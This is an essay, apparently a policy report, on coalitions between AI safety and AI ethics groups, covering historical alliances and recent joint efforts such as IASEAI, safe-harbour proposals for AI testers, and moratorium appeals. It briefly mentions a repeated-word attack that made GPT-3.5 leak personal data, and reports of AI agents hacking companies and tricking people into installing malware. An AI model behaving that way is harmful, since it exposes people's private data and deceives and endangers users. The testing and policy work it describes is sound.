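The stronger side also gained more. Congress held 27 hearings on pornography between 1981 and 1991, and heard 13 activists from each movement. Twelve of the conservatives represented organisations, compared with four of the feminists, and only one hearing included witnesses from both movements. The conservatives borrowed the feminists' language about harm to women but used it to ask for stricter obscenity laws, which the feminists opposed. Bills introduced in Congress followed the conservatives' approach. The conservatives would probably have done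 well without feminist help because the Reagan administration was sympathetic to them, so the case does not prove that collaboration made the feminists worse off.

Whittier developed the classification mainly from this one case, though she lists several others, including left-wing and right-wing campaigners against globalisation. The classification is useful for AI because members of the two communities belong in different columns of the table. Gebru and Torres regard AI safety as part of a harmful project, so they would count as opponents. Many researchers who publish on both subjects would see the communities as compatible or would have no strong view. An AI ethics group that rejects everything about AI safety could still testify for the same audit law as an AI safety group, but at a separate hearing and for its own reasons.

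The case also partly supports Maréchal's warning to progressives about allying with effective altruists. Keeping its distance protects a group's reputation, but it does not stop a richer or better-connected opponent from shaping the law. A weaker group would need to decide what wording it could accept before publicly supporting the cause.

### Conditions to test on AI

These findings suggest several predictions about when AI safety and AI ethics organisations will form coalitions. The predictions apply to political campaigns, not joint research, and the evidence behind them comes mostly from American movements, many of them on the left. A fair test would have to include cases where the two communities could have worked together but did not, because successful coalitions alone cannot show whether a condition made any difference.

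1. The two communities will combine more often behind one specific demand than behind a shared account of what is wrong with AI. The demand will be one that each side would want even if the other did not exist.
2. Most coalitions will begin with a person or organisation that had already worked with both communities.
3. Coalitions will form more often after a threat or opportunity that affects both communities than after one that affects only one of them.
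4. Organisations with broad goals, such as civil rights or consumer groups, will join earlier and more often than organisations devoted to a single AI risk.
5. Coalitions will be more common when the partners have money and staff to spare. If one partner is much richer, the final demands will tend to favour it.
6. The more two organisations disagree, the looser their cooperation will be. Those with compatible beliefs may run a joint campaign, while outright opponents will at most support the same measure separately.

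## How did some alliances overcome distrust, and at what cost?

After forming a coalition, partners who distrust each other still have to decide who leads and whose fears to emphasise in public. In Boston, residents of a poor, largely Black district and peace activists from better-off areas had to settle these questions while opposing the same laboratory. American trade unions and environmental groups faced similar ones when they campaigned together for the right to know which toxic chemicals companies were using.

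### Two fears about one laboratory

In 2003 the US government chose Boston University's medical campus as the site of a biosafety level 4 laboratory, which has the highest level of containment and is used for work on lethal diseases such as Ebola. The site was in Roxbury, which already had junkyards, incinerators and truck depots and ranked as the eighth most polluted community in Massachusetts. Residents had been helping the city plan new development there, and hoped for a hotel or grocery store that would employ local people. They said that when some of them asked about the laboratory's risks at a public meeting, a university official refused to discuss the details until they knew more.

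The residents' group feared an accident, and also saw the laboratory as another sign that officials could ignore poor Black people. Activists from outside Boston, most of them white, well educated and middle class, began to join them that autumn. Many thought the laboratory was part of a military build-up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and would violate international agreements on biological weapons. Others objected to spending public health money on exotic diseases instead of common ones.

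Beamish and Luebbers (2009), in *Alliance Building across Social Movements*, studied how this alliance, the Stop the Bioterror Lab Coalition, held together. They interviewed 94 participants in the dispute, 40 at length and 54 by telephone. Sixty-two of the interviewees were active in the coalition, and the rest included supporters of the laboratory. The coalition listed 58 member groups, 35 of them from outside the city, but only eight to ten played a leading part in its decisions.

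### How the partners worked together

Beamish and Luebbers identify four practices that kept the coalition going, the earliest of which they call "cause affirmation". The outside activists agreed to make the unfair treatment of Roxbury the coalition's main public complaint. They kept their own reasons for opposing the laboratory, but peace and weapons control became secondary themes. Some suburban activists had said at early meetings that the laboratory would develop biological weapons, and a peace activist recalled that "the community people didn't like that".

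The residents also insisted on leading. Important plans needed a majority vote at a coalition meeting and then approval from the residents' leader and her closest colleagues. One resident explained that white progressives with more resources might join a local struggle, get more of the funding and end up in charge. Some outside activists disliked this arrangement and thought the leader was authoritarian. Others accepted it because they had long wanted to work across Boston's racial divisions, and one said making the alliance work was in some ways more important to her than defeating the laboratory.

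The partners also divided the work, but only after an argument. The outside groups had drafted a state bill to regulate the laboratory because they expected the university to build it regardless. The residents thought that asking for regulation meant admitting that the laboratory could be built. After a long discussion, the coalition voted to make street protest and pressure on city politicians its main strategy, and to use legislation as a second way to stop the laboratory. The residents canvassed their neighbourhoods and filled public meetings, while the outside groups wrote newspaper articles, collected signatures and won votes against the laboratory in nearby towns. This arrangement suited each side's skills and left them fewer joint decisions to quarrel over.

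The harshest practice was exclusion. The residents' group threw out its own co-chairman, who had been appearing on television several times a week, for "looking out for himself". The coalition expelled the leader of an anti-war group for holding fundraising parties without telling anyone. An organisation that had helped the residents in earlier campaigns also left, after a dispute about who was working for whom. Beamish and Luebbers think the expulsions reassured residents that nobody would take over their cause. But the coalition lost skilled people, and a peace activist called one of the expulsions a disaster. A Roxbury activist pointed out that those expelled could still fight the laboratory on their own.

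The partners also gradually adopted each other's concerns. Activists on both sides kept retelling the story of the official who had dismissed the residents' questions, and some who had joined over peace or public health said opposing racism had become their main reason for staying. The residents let a few trusted outsiders take part in more decisions. One resident who had first objected only to the location came to believe that nobody should have to live near such a laboratory, because its only real purpose was to make weapons.

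Most of the members interviewed had stayed in the coalition, so the study probably makes these practices look gentler than they were, although the expelled co-chairman was also interviewed. Beamish and Luebbers compare Boston with an earlier case, studied by the sociologist Paul Lichterman, in which green activists and groups fighting toxic pollution failed to form an alliance. The greens treated activism as a personal commitment, while the other groups expected loyalty to a community. Boston's activists differed in much the same way, and Beamish and Luebbers attribute their better result to the immediate threat from the laboratory and to the outside activists' prior wish to build such an alliance. Both explanations are plausible, but two cases cannot show which mattered more.

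### What became of the laboratory

The coalition did not stop the laboratory, which received final approval in February 2006 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency paying for much of it. Klare Allen of Safety Net, one of the groups leading the opposition, conceded that "they will construct a building", according to Miller's *NIH OKs embattled Boston biolab*. Allen said opponents would now try to make sure it operated as safely as possible. Roxbury activists had rejected a similar position when the outside groups proposed it.

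Residents nevertheless sued that May to stop the federal funding. The university and NIH then agreed to a second, much broader study of the risks, as Miller reports in *Boston biolab plan will be reassessed*. Construction continued in the meantime. An independent panel of the National Academies also found serious flaws in the case for the laboratory.

The university completed the building in 2009 but could not use it for level 4 research for another eight years. In 2014 the city council voted down a proposed ban on such research, and a court ruled in the laboratory's favor. Boston University's *NEIDL Takes Two Steps toward Full Operation* called the case the final legal hurdle. The city's health commission approved the work in December 2017, according to Boston University's *NEIDL BSL-4 Lab Gets Green Light* (2017). In November 2026 the laboratory received another $57.5 million in federal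 money over five years. Boston University (2026) reports that its researchers have joined an international effort to develop and test a vaccine against a rare Ebola virus that has killed nearly 5,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Beamish and Luebbers count a coalition's survival as a form of success, and by that standard this one had done well by 2009. It also helped delay the most dangerous research and force closer scrutiny of the risks. But the vaccine research is evidence against the belief that such a laboratory could only be meant for weapons. Partners who learn to trust each other may also start repeating each other's claims without checking them. AI safety and AI ethics groups would run the same risk if they endorsed each other's claims about AI models out of loyalty.

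### Why unions and environmentalists wanted the same information

Rules against pollution can threaten jobs, so unions and environmental groups often have a conflict of interest that the Boston partners did not. In *Labor and the Environmental Movement*, Obach finds a threat to jobs in virtually every dispute between the two movements. A demand for information mostly avoids this problem, since a company can tell people what is in a barrel without closing the factory.

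Workers wanted this information because many handled chemicals they knew only by code names. *Fighting Toxic Ignorance* (Derickson, 2025) describes an oil refinery in Houston where managers painted over the information on barrels and replaced it with a meaningless code. A union safety officer who asked why was told that workers would refuse to handle the barrels if they knew what was in them. Workers who didn't know a chemical's name could not look up its dangers, tell a doctor about it or bargain for protection from it.

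People who lived near factories needed the same chemical names as the workers did. In Bridesburg, an industrial part of Philadelphia, journalists reported in 1975 that more than fifty workers at one chemical plant had died of cancer. Bridesburg's cancer death rate was twice the national rate, according to the Public Interest Law Center's *Community Right to Know*. *Blue-Green Coalitions* points out that environmental campaigners who asked companies and state officials about pollution met much the same resistance as safety campaigners inside the factories. A single list of chemicals could therefore help a union negotiate for better ventilation and help residents find out what was in their air.

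Van Dyke and Amos cite a 2010 study of labour-environment coalitions by Brian Mayer, Phil Brown and Rachel Morello-Frosch as evidence that consistent beliefs help coalitions form. The belief that mattered most in the right-to-know campaigns was that people exposed to a dangerous chemical are entitled to know what it is. This belief was fairly narrow, and unions and environmentalists could agree on it without agreeing about how many factories a region should have.

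### How the campaigners learned to cooperate

The labor and environmental movements had cooperated before. In January 1973 the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union went on strike against Shell, the only major oil company that had refused its health and safety demands. Eleven environmental groups supported the strike and promoted a boycott of Shell, which Derickson calls unprecedented. The settlement gave the union access to Shell's records of worker illness and death.

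During the 1970s, union members, doctors and students also formed local committees on occupational safety and health. Workers and professionals distrusted each other at first. The organiser Daniel Berman advised the professionals to let workers speak for themselves and lead the discussion of strategy, and told them "don't push your own politics". An organiser in Chicago similarly warned against lecturing local unions about socialism at the first meeting.

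The advice didn't always work. A committee in Pittsburgh began with a conference that followed Berman's plan, but the committee later offended cautious union leaders, and people further to the left complained that it was not revolutionary enough. In the San Francisco area, left-wing factions drove many unions away. Berman concluded that the quickest way to destroy such a committee was to denounce all union leaders in the name of ordinary workers.

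The Philadelphia committee did better, partly because it could show unions practical results, such as safer chemicals and a new ventilation system at one factory. In 1979 it helped found the Delaware Valley Toxics Coalition, which grew to more than forty organisations. Its members included unions, neighbourhood associations, Friends of the Earth and local branches of the Sierra Club and the Audubon Society.

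### From Philadelphia to Congress

The Philadelphia coalition wanted a city law that would give workers and residents the same rights to information. At a council hearing in October 1980, a union activist opened a gas canister labelled only "X17". Council members scattered and pleaded to know what they were breathing. The canister held compressed air. The committee backed the bill, which became law in January 1981 after the coalition's lawyers negotiated a compromise with the city and industry. Employers who used any of 450 substances had to label the containers and file safety information with city agencies, where anyone could ask to see it, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Philadelphia Worker and Community Right-to-Know Act*.

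Other campaigners copied the law. New Jersey was the second-largest chemical manufacturing state, and many homes there were close to factories. Labour, environmental, firefighters' and community groups worked with politicians to design a state law, which passed in 1983. The Public Interest Law Center, which helped write it, says it was widely recognised as the most comprehensive law of its kind.

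By August 1983, ten states had right-to-know laws with somewhat different requirements. This caused serious trouble for companies that sold chemicals nationwide, so they had a reason to want a single federal rule. The Reagan administration had withdrawn an earlier proposal for such a rule in 1981, but issued its own in November 1983. Derickson explains that the rule required employers to label hazardous materials, provide safety data and train their workers. In return, it overrode as many state and local requirements as possible.

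The federal rule gave workers much of what they wanted but did little for people living near the factories. New Jersey's alliance still held together, and its organisation, the New Jersey Work Environment Council, continued to campaign for both safer workplaces and a cleaner environment. It probably helped that union members and environmentalists there lived close to the same factories.

Residents elsewhere gained similar rights only after a disaster. In December 1984 gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people in and around the plant. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, which had a similar plant in West Virginia. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act as part of a larger law on toxic waste sites. The act's supporters presented it as a response to Bhopal and one other emergency,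 according to *Community Right-to-Know* (2008).

The act required companies to report their use and release of hazardous chemicals. Some did not, and the Public Interest Law Center filed six complaints against companies in Philadelphia, all of which settled or agreed to court orders.

The coalitions clearly brought about the state and local laws, and those laws pushed the federal government to issue a workplace rule. The coalitions' part in the 1986 act is harder to measure. Congress might have acted after Bhopal anyway, but by then it had several years of state and local laws to copy.

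The campaigners achieved all this during a recession, while unions were losing members and a hostile administration was in office. But federal grants had paid for staff and expertise before conditions worsened. Under President Carter, nearly half of the twenty local safety committees had received grants for training workers, as had many unions. The campaigners' success therefore does not necessarily contradict the usual finding that coalitions need plentiful resources.

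### Why some alliances last longer than others

Repeated contact can change opponents' minds even when their interests conflict. Obach tells the story of Sandy Fonda, who led a small environmental group in Fulton County, New York, and Bill Towne, a union official who represented workers in the local tanneries. In the 1980s Fonda's group wanted the tanneries to pay for cleaning up their waste. The owners said this would ruin them, and Towne took their side. He once slammed a door in Fonda's face to keep her out of a press conference.

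Members of a statewide network of unions and environmental groups knew both of them and urged them to talk. In 1989 they agreed to answer questions together at one of the network's workshops. A year later they both joined the board of a local college, where they took the same side in disputes about its funding. When the state proposed a stricter standard for the local river in the mid-1990s, the tanneries again predicted ruin. This time Towne opposed them and read out their ten-year-old promise to meet the standard later. Obach chose a successful case to begin the book, and the two joined the college board by chance, but the change in Towne's position is well documented.

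Coalitions need money as well as friendships, and one that depends on a single partner's budget can end when that partner needs the money elsewhere. In the 1980s, national labour and environmental leaders helped set up networks in several states to resist the Reagan administration's attack on regulation. The one in Wisconsin lasted ten years. According to Van Dyke and Amos, Obach found that unions supplied its support staff and means of communication, and that member groups began to take positions on issues they had ignored. The network collapsed after the unions' contributions declined. Differences in beliefs and poor communication also played a part, so money was probably not the only cause.

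A coalition can also end because its opponent loses. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas studied an American antiwar coalition that formed while George W. Bush was president. After the Democrats won the White House in 2008, many Democrats stopped protesting because they had seen Republican leaders as the source of the problem. The coalition dissolved, although American troops were still fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. An AI coalition that united against one president or one chief executive might also be short-lived.

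Disagreements that partners have set aside can also return. Feminists for Life, an American group opposed to abortion, worked with other feminist organisations in the early 1970s on equal rights and violence against women. Feminist groups seldom discussed abortion then. After the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade* made abortion a central issue for those groups, Feminists for Life had increasing trouble finding partners. AI safety and AI ethics groups might have similar trouble working together if they agreed not to discuss whether anyone should build AGI and a government then put the question to a vote.

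### When one partner has more money

In Boston the better-off partner made most of the early concessions. In Canada the Raging Grannies, a rowdy movement of older women, also made concessions because they wanted to work with Indigenous environmental campaigners. They dressed more conventionally, made room for Indigenous activists at their gatherings and contributed resources to Indigenous protests.

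To win support abroad, the Ogoni of the Niger Delta had to adapt their own message, talking more about pollution than about autonomy. Clifford Bob, the political scientist who studied them, also stressed the media skills of their leader, the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa. Neighbouring peoples had similar grievances but no such leader, and failed to find international partners.

The Ogoni gained attention that their neighbours never got, so changing their message may well have been worth it. But as a result, their allies supported a somewhat different cause from the one the Ogoni cared about most. An AI ethics group could face the same choice if a wealthy AI safety funder offered to support its work on audits but not its work on labour rights.

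The Boston residents also had less money than their allies, but they kept control of their message. The outside activists needed them because a campaign against a laboratory in Roxbury would have looked odd without local residents. The Ogoni, by contrast, needed their foreign partners more than those partners needed them. A group's bargaining power therefore depends on both its budget and how easily its partner could replace it.

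### Which practices recur

Several of these practices appear in more than one alliance. The table draws on the cases above, on other studies that Van Dyke and Amos review, and on *School custodians and green cleaners*, in which Senier, Mayer and colleagues describe a campaign for safer cleaning products in Boston's public schools.

| Practice | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Allies defer to the people most directly affected | Boston laboratory; local safety committees; a labour-community alliance in which community groups let unions speak for workers |
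| Partners do different jobs | Boston laboratory; the national right-to-know petition of 1977; a comparison of 14 protests, in which dividing the work went with larger crowds |
| People with ties to both sides bring them together | Fulton County; Boston schools |
| Trust and shared goals grow through repeated contact | Boston laboratory; Fulton County; Wisconsin network |
| One partner can veto the others' plans | Boston laboratory only |
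| The coalition expels members who act alone | Boston laboratory only |
| Supporters question the people who act in the coalition's name | One alliance of religious groups only |
| Partners unite behind a demand for information | Right-to-know campaigns only, though in many cities and states |

The practices that recur are better supported than the others, but the evidence comes mostly from alliances that lasted for years. The local safety committees are a partial exception, because some failed early. Pittsburgh's failed despite having much the same advice as Philadelphia's about letting workers lead, so deferring to the people most affected is evidently not enough to keep an alliance together.

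## What joint work on AI has achieved so far

No alliance between AI safety and AI ethics is old enough to compare with the ones in Boston or New Jersey. But researchers from both communities have started to join the same association and write papers together, and since 2025 campaigners have built several coalitions on AI. Most of these coalitions join AI safety organisations to unions, churches and child-safety groups. When a teachers' union signs a statement with the Future of Life Institute, the statement gains support, but this is not evidence that the institute gets on any better with Gebru's colleagues at DAIR.

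### A shared association

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most visible attempt to bring both communities into one organization. Its president is Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 pause letter. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian communications group affiliated with IASEAI, Russell chaired a steering committee that began work in May 2024, when the international cooperation that followed the British AI safety summit was stalling. The association became a non-profit that November and now has more than 2,000 members. It wants researchers to develop AI that is provably safe and ethical, and governments to adopt enforceable rules instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

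The first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), held in Paris in February 2025, had more than 40 talks on subjects from disinformation to interpretability. Speakers included Hinton, Bengio and Tegmark, as well as Margaret Mitchell and Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute. The association ended the meeting with a ten-point call to action, which the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) describes as priorities for policymakers, researchers and industry. These included binding safety standards and more public money for research. The second conference, at UNESCO House in Paris in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

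Mitchell's role in IASEAI is the best evidence that the association involves the AI ethics community. Mitchell helped write the 2023 reply to the pause letter and now sits on the IASEAI Council, which advises the association and develops its policies. The Council also includes Sasha Luccioni, who measures the energy that AI models use, and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies how data and AI affect society. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has joined IASEAI as an affiliate. One Council working group deals with people's right to know when AI systems are shaping decisions about them. Unions and environmentalists also found it easiest to unite behind a demand for information.

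Much of the association's money comes from the AI safety side. The Future of Life Institute's two grant pages titled *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025 and 2026) list $1.85 million and $1.95 million, respectively, for general support. Critics of AI safety could reasonably ask what would happen if the Council's AI ethics members wanted something the institute disliked. Nothing public suggests that such a conflict has arisen.

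People who sit on a council together also don't necessarily do research together. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference, which appeared in July 2026, contain 58 items, including a study of which chores people want robots to do and a method for stopping language models from revealing private information. The range is wide, but a conference can publish both safety and ethics papers without researchers from the two fields working together. One person could count the papers with authors from both fields in a few days.

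### Protecting people who test AI systems

Two papers led by Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, are better examples of joint research. They concern outsiders who test AI systems for faults without a contract from the company. Such testers have to make a model misbehave, but most companies' terms of service forbid this. A company can close a tester's account, and the tester may also fear a lawsuit. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after Southen used its image generator to produce near-copies of film stills.

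In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Southen and their co-authors asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tested its systems in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing faults. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts. Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, they suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vouch for testers. They also suggested that anyone who lost an account should be able to appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support, including Deborah Raji, who had worked with Buolamwini on audits of face recognition.

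The second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), deals with what happens after a tester finds something. In 2023 researchers noticed that if they asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to repeat one word endlessly, it eventually produced pieces of its training data, including strangers' names and phone numbers. A fault like this may exist in several companies' models, but a tester usually has no standard way to report it and may tell only one company. Longpre and colleagues proposed three remedies:

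- a standard form for reporting a flaw, which would state which systems it affects, how to reproduce it and who might suffer
- a programme at each company that accepts reports about all kinds of flaws and protects the people who send them
- a coordination centre that passes each report to every company whose models may have the same flaw

The report form could work as a boundary object. A researcher who studies discrimination and one who studies loss of control could fill in the same fields about very different faults, without having to say which was worse.

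The authors came from both communities, although many would probably reject either label. Markus Anderljung works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which focuses on the dangers of advanced systems. Rumman Chowdhury led the AI ethics team at Twitter, and Alondra Nelson had joined Seth Lazar in calling for a sociotechnical approach to safety. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on both papers, doubt that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Several others were specialists in computer security, a field that settled similar arguments about reporting software faults years ago. Agreement was probably easier because this third field had an established practice to copy.

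Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to what the 2024 paper proposed. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models in good faith. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Anderljung and Rishi Bommasani, who both co-wrote the 2025 paper, were vice-chairs of groups that drafted the code. The papers may therefore have influenced it, but the idea of protecting good-faith testers was already common in computer security.

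The adopted parts favour AI safety. The code's safety chapter covers large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 offered selected testers rewards for getting past their safeguards against dangerous requests, including some about biological weapons. A tester who finds that a model gives worse medical advice in one dialect has gained less from these measures. Chowdhury's team at Twitter ran a public contest in 2021 to find bias in one of the company's algorithms, but Elon Musk dismissed most of the team after buying the company. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office also declined to exempt AI testers from a law against bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought the main obstacle to testing was the companies' terms of service, not the law.

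The two communities could write the proposals together, but companies could still choose the half that suited them. The audit bill discussed earlier had the same weakness, although companies had to negotiate in that case.

### The vote on state AI laws

The largest political success so far was defensive. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban would have covered laws against biased hiring software as well as any on catastrophic risk, so both communities stood to lose.

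Organisations close to both the AI ethics and AI safety communities opposed the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. On the ethics side, Amba Kak, co-director of AI Now, testified against it in the House. On the safety side, the Future of Life Institute, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned against it. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organised a letter from more than 100 organisations, including civil rights groups and the union for workers at Google's parent company. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and, separately, 17 Republican governors also wrote to Congress. No single coalition ran or funded the campaign.

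In the Senate, supporters tried to save the ban by tying it to federal money for broadband, then by shortening it to five years with exceptions for child safety and for performers' voices and likenesses. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, accepted the shorter version but withdrew her support within days, after child-safety and other groups objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

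The campaigns had persuaded fewer senators than the margin suggests. Once the compromise collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the ban's chief sponsor, voted to remove it. Republican governors and the country music industry also had more influence over Blackburn than any AI researcher did. The campaigns probably helped by continuing to raise so many objections that no single exception could satisfy everyone. An exemption for child safety alone would have given AI ethics and AI safety groups nothing, so neither had a reason to accept it.

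The ban would have made state safety laws for the most advanced models unenforceable. Without it, states stayed free to legislate, although the Trump administration kept looking for other ways to restrain them. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three such laws warned that AI agents had hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software (New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)).

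Some of the best-known AI ethics bodies formed a coalition of their own that July, before the administration published its AI plan. The coalition's members, as listed by the AI Now Institute, include DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League and the New York research institute Data & Society, along with unions and racial justice groups. The coalition objected to a plan "written by and for tech billionaires". The ethics bodies are evidently willing to join coalitions, so a general dislike of them cannot explain their absence from others.

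### Red lines and superintelligence

Two international appeals followed in the autumn of 2025. In September, AI safety organisations and Russell's research centre at Berkeley called on governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (*Red Lines*). A red line is a use or behaviour that no developer may allow, such as a system copying itself without permission. More than 200 prominent people supported the call, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. With less than a month until the deadline, governments have not reached an agreement.

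The Future of Life Institute organised the second appeal, in October. According to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures within days.

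Signatories described the demand differently. In The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, Russell says that it is not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Others plainly wanted a ban. Similar vagueness helped the nuclear freeze attract broad support, but Congress later exploited that vagueness. No legislature has yet had to decide what the superintelligence statement means. According to People Matters, the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute hoped it would give people "social permission" to talk about the issue. It may have met that modest goal, but it has not produced a law.

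The best-known researchers who signed came from machine learning and AI safety. The wording was hard for many AI ethics critics to accept. Bender thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, so she would have little use for a law against it. Gebru, who thinks no one should try to build AGI, could object that the prohibition ends once scientists are satisfied. The text mentioned civil liberties and economic upheaval, but it asked for nothing that would help people harmed by existing systems.

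### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The institute's next project, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), had a much longer list of demands. It grew out of discussions in January 2026 among about 90 political, religious and community leaders, who met in a New Orleans hotel without knowing beforehand who else would be there. They included conservative academics, union representatives, organisers of Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign and supporters of Donald Trump, according to The Verge Today's *Pro human ai declaration fli* (2026). The institute released the declaration in March.

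The declaration's principles fall under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, preserving liberty, and holding companies accountable. The institute's press release, Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026), counts 33 principles, while Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34. The principles include the earlier demand about superintelligence as well as several concerns that Gebru and her co-authors listed in 2023, such as the concentration of power.

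The declaration drew support from 313 organisations. Its website features 42 of them, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Common Cause, Public Citizen, and the AI safety groups ControlAI and Pause AI. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also appears on the page, but it issued a separate statement endorsing only the spirit of the declaration. Unions often do this when they agree with a cause but do not want to be held to every provision.

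AI Now, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data & Society are not among the 42. The member of that group closest to AI ethics is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which rates governments' AI policies against democratic values and works on bias and human rights. The 42 are only a selection from the full 313, so the missing organisations could be among the rest, but the organisers would probably have named DAIR or AI Now if either had joined.

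The declaration led to a more permanent body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, with more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its founders include Aguirre and Frank McCourt, a billionaire who set up Project Liberty to give people more control over their data. The steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the advisory group Ergo Impact, the Omidyar Network and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. They have divided the work into policy, technical design, cooperation among countries other than the United States and China, public messages, and markets.

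The coalition's members range from AI Safety Asia to the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy institute, but do not include AI Now or the Algorithmic Justice League. However, the Omidyar Network is also one of the ten funders of Humanity AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. It therefore has ties to the foundations that usually support AI ethics and could introduce the two groups. So far the coalition has published plans and principles, but no law or company policy is clearly its work.

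### A moratorium call from rights groups

In 2026 some organisations concerned mainly with present harms began to make demands that had once come only from the AI safety community. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down in case this became necessary (Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September the heads of several companies also called for a slowdown. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, responded that nobody could trust "these self-interested billionaires" but that people should believe them about the danger (Fight for the Future (2026), *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*). Greer wanted strict regulation that addressed both past and future harms.

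Greer therefore shares Bender and Hanna's distrust of the companies' motives but does not conclude, as they do, that the danger is imaginary.

On 29 September, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts went further and demanded an immediate global moratorium on "frontier AI", which they defined as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). They work on subjects including digital rights, labour, racial justice and the environment. Their statement, published in full in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), asks governments to stop the development and sale of such models, companies to comply at once, and investors to pause their funding.

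The moratorium would last until five conditions were met. Independent assessors would have to certify each model before release and confirm that people could contain it and shut it down. Companies would have to disclose their safety spending, incidents and failed tests. They would also have to prevent human rights and environmental abuses throughout their supply chains, with criminal liability for executives. Governments would have to prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it. Finally, AI in critical sectors such as health and finance would have to be strictly controlled.

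Two of these conditions, containment and the ban on runaway self-improvement, could have come from an AI safety organisation. Most of the others come from human rights and labour campaigns. The supporters also mention an existential threat and mass fraud in the same paragraph, without ranking them. The pause letter also combined such concerns, but it came from an AI safety organisation, while the 2026 call came from the AI ethics side.

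The demand for a moratorium has not reunited the research communities, since most of these organisations are advocates and some had never taken part in the quarrel. Governments have not adopted the moratorium, and it is so broad that few are likely to. But the demand weakens the idea that anyone who works on present harms must regard the fear of losing control of AI as a distraction.

Other appeals have begun to combine the two sets of concerns. The Elders, a group of former national leaders and other public figures, warned of catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks alongside discrimination, mass surveillance and the water that data centres use. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition by popular online video makers, calls for a global slowdown and mentions scams, deepfakes and artists' livelihoods as well as the possible end of humanity. The Center for AI Safety,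 which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, is due to deliver the signatures to lawmakers. A safety organisation can broaden its message without consulting anyone in AI ethics, so the wording of an appeal is weak evidence of an alliance.

### The lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, a group of non-profits including the consumer organisation Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

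The plaintiffs treat the executives' warnings as admissions, which is awkward because the communities disagree about those warnings. Critics such as Bender consider them advertising, and a company that defended itself by saying its leaders had exaggerated would be agreeing with her.

Public Citizen, which has long worked on consumer protection, corporate power and money in politics, signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Broad organisations of this kind usually join coalitions early. The case is only weeks old and has not produced a ruling. If the court lets it proceed far enough, even an unsuccessful case could force companies to hand over internal documents about risk, which researchers in both communities would want to read.

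### Why established AI ethics bodies stayed out

The published record shows more clearly which groups are absent than whether they refused to join. AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League are not in the Pro-Human AI Coalition, but neither seems to have given a public reason. The New Orleans meeting was by invitation, so some AI ethics groups may not have been asked. Others may have disliked particular principles or signatories. A racial justice group, for example, would have difficulty explaining to its supporters why it had signed alongside Bannon.

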